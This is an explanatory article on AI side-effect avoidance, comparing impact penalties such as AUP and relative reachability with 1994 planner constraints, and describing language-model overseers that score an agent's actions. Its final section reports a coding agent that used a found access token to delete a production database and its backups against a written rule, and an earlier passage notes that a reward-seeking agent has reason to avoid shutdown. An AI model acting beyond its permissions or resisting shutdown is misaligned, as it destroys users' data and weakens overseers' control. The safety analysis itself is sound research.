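In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried AUP on a much larger problem than gridworlds, which have dozens of states. They used SafeLife, a test suite whose levels have billions of possible states. Wainwright and Eckersley built it from Conway's Game of Life and described it in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). In the Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, and a small disturbance can spread chaotically. In SafeLife, the agent earns rewards for building grey patterns or removing red ones, and the side effect score measures how far the green patterns end up from where they would have been without the agent.

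Learning values for many random goals would have taken far too long, so Turner and colleagues used only one goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress its observations into a single number, and this number served as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue that reward, then trained on its real task with the AUP penalty.

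They compared this agent with one that used PPO, a standard learning algorithm, without a penalty. On three building tasks, AUP caused 28%, 63% and 39% as many side effects as PPO. On the removal task, it caused three quarters as many. AUP earned less reward than PPO on the 63% task but matched or beat it on the other three. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because in a separate set of runs on the 28% task, AUP caused just over half as many side effects as PPO. They also tested the agents on the same levels used for training.

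With a cruder penalty for any difference from the starting state, the agent caused fewer side effects than with AUP in two tasks but earned less reward. In the one task where new cells kept appearing by themselves, it usually earned no reward. This is the weakness of the starting state baseline on a larger scale.

The agent did worse with more auxiliary goals, contrary to the gridworld results. It earned an average reward of 30.9 with one goal, 9.6 with four, and 0.2 with eight. Turner and colleagues could not explain this.

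### Known weaknesses and the replies to them

Both methods need a definition of doing nothing, but doing nothing can cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty compared with that baseline. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) concluded that impact penalties could not be used for continuous control, such as driving, until someone found safe baselines for it. Krakovna and colleagues had already argued in 2020 that a baseline should represent what happens by default, safe or not, because its purpose is to filter out events the agent did not cause. Such a baseline can therefore prevent interference even when the default is bad, but it still does not penalize the agent for spilling the coffee.

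Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, avoided the question by treating inaction as a purely symbolic action that leaves the world unchanged. In a world that changes by itself, however, comparing against this action would count natural changes as impact, as the starting state baseline does. Nayebi also extended AUP to agents that cannot observe the whole state, and made it one of five ranked objectives in a theoretical design for agents that accept correction.

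Krakovna also changed her mind about stepwise inaction. In the 2020 paper, she and her colleagues described an agent that must open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. From then on the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the agent has no incentive to close the door, even though people want this kind of offsetting.

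They therefore recommended returning to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting, for example by rewarding the agent for every moment the rescued vase stays intact. Lindner and colleagues objected that a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to ignore side effects of the rewarded state, that many tasks have no clear point of completion, and that an agent that keeps earning rewards has a reason to avoid shutdown. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna agreed that it is hard to specify all the good consequences of a task, such as people living longer after a cure for cancer, and said she had no good answer. Lindner and colleagues suggested using a causal model to separate the consequences of the task from the steps taken to complete it.

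Chaotic environments cause a different problem. If every movement eventually changes the weather, every action has a large measured impact, and the agent does best by staying still. Lowering λ lets it act, but also allows real damage. Lindner and colleagues favoured comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular futures. The idea came from Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, and Lindner and colleagues believed nobody had yet implemented it.

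Choosing λ is hard even without chaos. Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues objected that a single reduction might take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. The agent's reward can also be sensitive to λ. In SafeLife, raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the average reward from 30.9 to 12.1, and at 5 the agent earned nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts λ automatically while the agent is running.

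Computation limits relative reachability more than AUP, because the exact formula requires computing how reachable each state is from every other. In a deterministic world, the reward for future tasks in Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. A neural network that estimated the values could handle the puzzle and reduced side effects from 3 per episode to about 1. On the simple box environment, it still caused 0.22 side effects per episode, while the exact method caused none. Recent work on language model agents, such as *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) and *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), cites relative reachability as background for studying actions that agents cannot undo.

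The most fundamental objection is that the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is bad. Lindner and colleagues imagined a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of its waste. The penalty would be lower for a small amount of toxic waste than for a larger amount of harmless oxygen, and no value of λ would fix that. Krakovna said on AXRP that a useful impact measure probably can't be neutral about values. She thought designers could build human preferences into how states are described or weighted, though this gives up some of the hoped-for simplicity.

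Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the problem in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*. They tested an AUP-style penalty, with random auxiliary goals and a stepwise inaction baseline, in gridworlds where an agent can smash water vats that stand in its way. In the simplest gridworld, 99.5% of the vats survived with the penalty and 3.8% without it. In another, a person was trapped in the vat, and only smashing it would free them. The agent without a penalty freed the person 98.7% of the time, but only because the vat was on its shortest path. With the penalty, the rate fell to 0.3%. It rose to 99.8% when the researchers added a separate reward for improving the trapped person's situation.

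## Constraints and penalties compared

The example of the softbot deleting a file is small enough to work out by hand under both approaches. Suppose the file can be in one of three states. In P it is on disk, in B the agent has archived it to tape and removed it from disk, and in D it is permanently deleted. The agent starts in P with an order to free disk space. It gets 1 point for freeing the space by either method and loses 0.1 points for archiving. The agent can reach all three states from P or B, but it cannot leave D.

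Undiscounted relative reachability penalizes the agent for the share of states it can no longer reach. The penalty is 2/3 for deletion, which puts P and B out of reach, and 0 for archiving, which leaves every state reachable. With a weight of β = 0.3, deletion scores 1 − 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.8 and archiving scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the agent archives. It would delete the file if β were below 0.15.

The 1994 planner also archives files when given a dont-disturb rule that every file must be on disk or on tape. It doesn't compare scores, so it does this however much effort archiving takes.

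Without the tape drive, only states P and D remain. The 1994 planner refuses the order. For the penalized agent, deletion makes one of the two states unreachable, so it scores 1 − β/2, while doing nothing scores 0. The agent deletes the file whenever β is below 2. At β = 0.3, deletion scores 0.85, which is higher than its score with the tape drive, even though the file is lost in both cases. The penalty is smaller because the model contains fewer states.

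A user who had written restore instead of dont-disturb would also have lost the file, because the order takes priority over restore. So the 1994 user chooses between refusal and deletion by choosing a type of constraint, while the designer of a penalty chooses by setting β above or below 2. With a penalty, unlike with the constraints, the agent's choice can also depend on how much the order is worth. If an emergency made free space worth 100 points, an agent with β = 10 would obey the emergency order and still refuse the routine one.

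### Several files

Relative reachability does worse when a job involves several files, because each additional deletion adds less to the penalty. If each file has the same three states, deleting *k* files leaves a fraction 3⁻ᵏ of all states reachable, so the penalty is 1 − 3⁻ᵏ. This is 0.67 for one file, 0.89 for two and 0.96 for three.

Suppose the agent must remove three files to free enough space, and archiving each one lowers its score by 0.1. At β = 0.3, archiving all three scores 0.70 and deleting all three scores 0.71, so the agent deletes them, even though it saved the file when there was only one. The penalty can never exceed 1, so at this β the agent loses at most 0.3 points however much it destroys, while archiving lowers the score further with every file. A higher β would fix this, but the designer would have to know roughly how large the jobs will be.

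The 1994 planner checks each file separately and archives all three, but it can't distinguish more damage from less. If the tape had room for only two files, the planner would refuse the whole order, just as it would if all three were at risk.

### Who has to list what matters

Suppose the user's constraint protects only LaTeX files, and the disk also holds a spreadsheet. The 1994 planner accepts any plan that reaches the goal without breaking a rule, so it may delete the spreadsheet. The agent with the penalty treats the spreadsheet like any other file and archives it. The main advantage of penalties is that they protect files no rule mentions. The disadvantage is that the agent also spends effort archiving worthless temporary files, because the penalty weights every state equally.

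The penalty still depends on what someone chose to describe. If the state description records only LaTeX files, losing the spreadsheet doesn't change the state and incurs no penalty. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, discussed this problem for planners that learn their models from data. In the past, people usually wrote the model and the goal together, so the goal covered the facts they cared about. With a learned model, users may not know which facts it contains, or may expect the planner to apply common sense. A model with a large vocabulary at least allows an algorithm to detect side effects that the user forgot. If the model cannot represent a broken vase, neither a constraint nor a penalty can protect the vase directly.

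Krakovna and colleagues objected that explicit constraints tend to be task-specific and to require a lot of human input. The first objection doesn't fit dont-disturb very well, because Weld and Etzioni meant it as a standing instruction. A user writes the rule about tape copies once, and it applies to every later order. The second objection is harder to answer for an agent that handles more than files.

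### The omelette objection

Krakovna and colleagues also objected that constraints are too inflexible for general use. Their example was a rule that the agent must never make the starting state unreachable. An agent under this rule could not make an omelette, however high the reward, because it could not unbreak the eggs. A penalty would allow the omelette if the reward were large enough.

This is a good argument against a blanket rule of reversibility. It is weaker against dont-disturb, which covers only the conditions a user names. If the user protects the vase but not the eggs, the planner can make the omelette and leave the vase intact. The argument doesn't apply to restore as the 1994 algorithm handles it, because the planner breaks the eggs, finds no way to make them whole, abandons that clean-up goal and keeps the plan.

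Restore doesn't limit the number of eggs, though, so a planner could break a dozen to make a three-egg omelette. Relative reachability does penalize breaking extra eggs, but only slightly. If the kitchen has twelve eggs, each either whole or broken, the penalty is 0.875 for breaking three and 0.9998 for breaking all twelve. At β = 0.3, wasting nine eggs lowers the agent's score by less than 0.04 points. Min-consume, which Weld and Etzioni suggested for such cases, would minimize the number of eggs used. It is closer to a penalty than to their other constraints because it doesn't set a limit.

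### Guarantees and computation

If the assumptions of classical planning hold and the disavow rule is corrected, the 1994 planner never produces a plan that violates dont-disturb, no matter how valuable the order is. Relative reachability and AUP, in their original forms, do not guarantee this. In the file example, the outcome depended on β, the reward, the number of files and whether there was a tape drive.

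Both approaches need accurate information about what actions do, but the information comes from different sources. For the 1994 planner, someone has to write down the effects of each command. Krakovna and colleagues' agents learned which states they could reach by moving around a gridworld for thousands of episodes, and used a perfect model to work out what would happen if they did nothing. A softbot can't learn by trial and error on a disk that people are using, because it could delete their files.

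The computation needed for exact relative reachability also grows quickly. Ten files with three states each give 59,049 combinations, and about 3.5 billion pairs of states to compare. Krakovna and colleagues called the exact measure intractable beyond gridworlds and suggested using a representative set of states. The 1994 planner checks a command that deletes one file by comparing the command's effects with the constraint, however many other files are on the disk. It still has to search for a plan, which can be slow.

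### When other people are also at work

Both 1994 constraints use the starting state as their baseline. In the sushi gridworld, a penalty with the same baseline led the agent to take away a person's meal. Weld and Etzioni's informal statement of dont-disturb and their formula differ once other people act, so whether the 1994 planner would interfere in the same way depends on which version it follows.

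The rule as stated in words forbids only the agent's own actions from making the protected condition false. If a colleague deletes her own file while the softbot is working, the softbot violates the formula but not the verbal rule. To satisfy the formula, a planner that could predict the deletion would have to stop her or copy the file first. The 1994 algorithm would do neither, because it follows the verbal rule and tests only the effects of the agent's own actions.

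New files cause the opposite problem. If the colleague saves a file after the softbot receives its order, neither constraint protects the file, because it did not exist in the starting state. The disavow rule lets the softbot delete it as if the softbot had created it as a temporary file. An inaction baseline would protect the new file, since the colleague would have saved it with or without the softbot. Constraints could also use this baseline, by requiring that a protected condition hold whenever it would have held without the agent, but the agent would then have to predict what everyone else would do.

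Tidying can also get in people's way. Weld and Etzioni foresaw this for agents that clean up after humans, but it can also happen when an agent cleans up after itself. If the softbot uncompresses an old mail file and a colleague starts reading it, compressing the file again interrupts her.

Classical planning prevents one form of offsetting because a goal must be true when the plan ends. A planner told to get the vase off the conveyor belt can't put it back, whereas Krakovna and colleagues' agent could collect its reward and then put the vase back. This requirement protects only what the goal mentions. If an agent closes a valve to inspect a pipe and happens to stop a leak, a restore constraint on the valve makes the agent reopen it and restart the leak.

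### Penalties inside a planner

Klassen and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*. One of their methods resembles a soft version of restore that covers every fact in the model. In planning research, a "fluent" is a fact that can change, such as "this square is oily". A fluent-preserving plan reaches the goal and leaves as many fluents as possible at their starting values, apart from changes the goal requires.

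To find such a plan, Klassen and colleagues rewrote the problem so that an existing planner could solve it. After reaching the goal, the planner must check every fluent not in the goal. Each check adds a penalty of 1 if the fluent has changed from its original value, and no penalty otherwise. The plan with the lowest total penalty is therefore the one with the fewest side effects.

As with restore, only the final state matters and the goal comes first, but nobody has to list the conditions. The planner also considers tidiness while choosing how to reach the goal, which avoids the flaw in Weld and Etzioni's two-phase procedure. However, it has to find the best plan rather than any acceptable one, a requirement Weld and Etzioni had wanted to avoid. Klassen and colleagues reported that planning to avoid side effects took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning.

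In one of Klassen and colleagues' test problems, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches. Animals can't cross the oil, and the truck can clean at most three squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The researchers also looked for plans that blocked the fewest of the animals' planned routes, and plans that left the fewest of the animals' goals unreachable by any route. A dash in the table marks a figure they did not report.

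| What the planner minimized | Changed facts | Blocked routes | Unreachable goals | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary planning) | 17 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 s |
| Changed facts | 13 | 3 | 3 | 20.2 s |
| Blocked routes | – | 1 | – | 6.5 s |
| Unreachable goals | – | – | 1 | 38.0 s |

Minimizing changed facts left four more facts unchanged but didn't help the animals, because an oily square counts the same whether or not it blocks the raccoon. This fluent-preserving method did better on some other problems, in one case cutting the number of unreachable goals from two to zero. The plans that helped the animals required a list of the animals' goals or routes. Klassen and colleagues wrote that list by hand, so people still had to specify what mattered, though in terms of other agents' goals instead of protected conditions.

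Klassen and colleagues also pointed out that an agent can preserve its own abilities while reducing those of others, as when a tall robot puts an object on a shelf that shorter agents can't reach. The same problem arises in the file example, where archiving carries no penalty because the softbot can read the tape, even if the file's owner can't.

The avoid conditions that Steinmetz and colleagues studied are hard constraints, and stricter than dont-disturb. If a single file were missing from both disk and tape at the start, the forbidden condition would already hold and no plan would be valid. Their planners can also use simplified versions of a problem to detect when the condition has become unavoidable. A softbot with a full tape might then refuse an order early instead of searching through many plans that cannot succeed.

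### A penalty with a guarantee

Overman and Bayati gave an AUP-style penalty a guarantee of a different kind, a limit on how often things go wrong on average. Their agent rates the usefulness of each available action and subtracts λ times a penalty. Several "overseers", which can be smaller language models, score each action, and the penalty measures how far these scores differ from their scores for a safe default action. After each action, the agent receives a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 that measures how bad the result was, and it adjusts λ:

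λ_new = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the average loss the user is willing to accept and η is the step size. Losses above α make the agent more cautious, and losses below α make it less so. Overman and Bayati proved that after T actions the average loss is at most:

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough that the agent always chooses the default. If λ₀ = 0, λ̄ = 1 and η = 0.1, the extra term is 11/T. It allows an additional 0.11 after 100 actions but only 0.011 after 1,000.

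They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with a scheme for labelling ethical violations, and used a language model to detect them. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, targets of 5%, 10% and 15% produced violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without the penalty. The agent with the 15% target earned about as much reward as the agent without a penalty (55.5 against 54.0), but the one with the 5% target earned only 39.5.

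This guarantee is weaker than that of dont-disturb, which permits no violations. The method requires a default action that is always safe and feedback about each loss but, unlike dont-disturb, it doesn't require a correct description of every action. λ rises only after a loss, so the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, as Overman and Bayati acknowledged.

### A deleted production database

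In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the startup's founder, Crane, identified the agent as Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A single command deleted the database and its volume-level backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage.

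The cloud provider, Railway, published its own version of events. According to Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token on the user's computer that gave it control of the whole account. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but it deleted one as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Railway later recovered the data.

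A dont-disturb constraint modelled on the tape rule would have covered this case by requiring every database to exist either live or as a backup. But the planner would also have needed an accurate description of the delete command. If the description had omitted the command's effect on the backups, the planner would have predicted that a copy would survive, and it would have allowed the deletion.

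The agent would also have needed a check it could not bypass. According to Crane, it broke a written rule against destructive commands, acting on a guess that the deletion would affect only a test environment. A language model can fail to follow a written instruction, whereas the 1994 planner can't add an action to its plan unless the action passes the test.

To prevent the deletion, a relative reachability penalty would have needed the information that deletion was permanent, a state description that included the database, and a weight high enough to outweigh the value of the fix. It would not have needed to distinguish the live database from a test copy, because permanently deleting either one makes some states unreachable. Overman and Bayati's method could have prevented the deletion only if the overseers' scores for it had differed enough from their scores for the default, and λ had been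 high enough beforehand.

Railway changed the environment instead. Its dashboard already let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, and the company extended this to commands sent by programs. Weld and Etzioni had noted that reversible commands make it easier for an agent to clean up after itself. However, the delay could hide the damage from an impact penalty. Just after the command, the agent can still recover the database, so undiscounted relative reachability measures no loss. A stepwise penalty would detect the loss only if its inaction rollout continued past the 48 hours.
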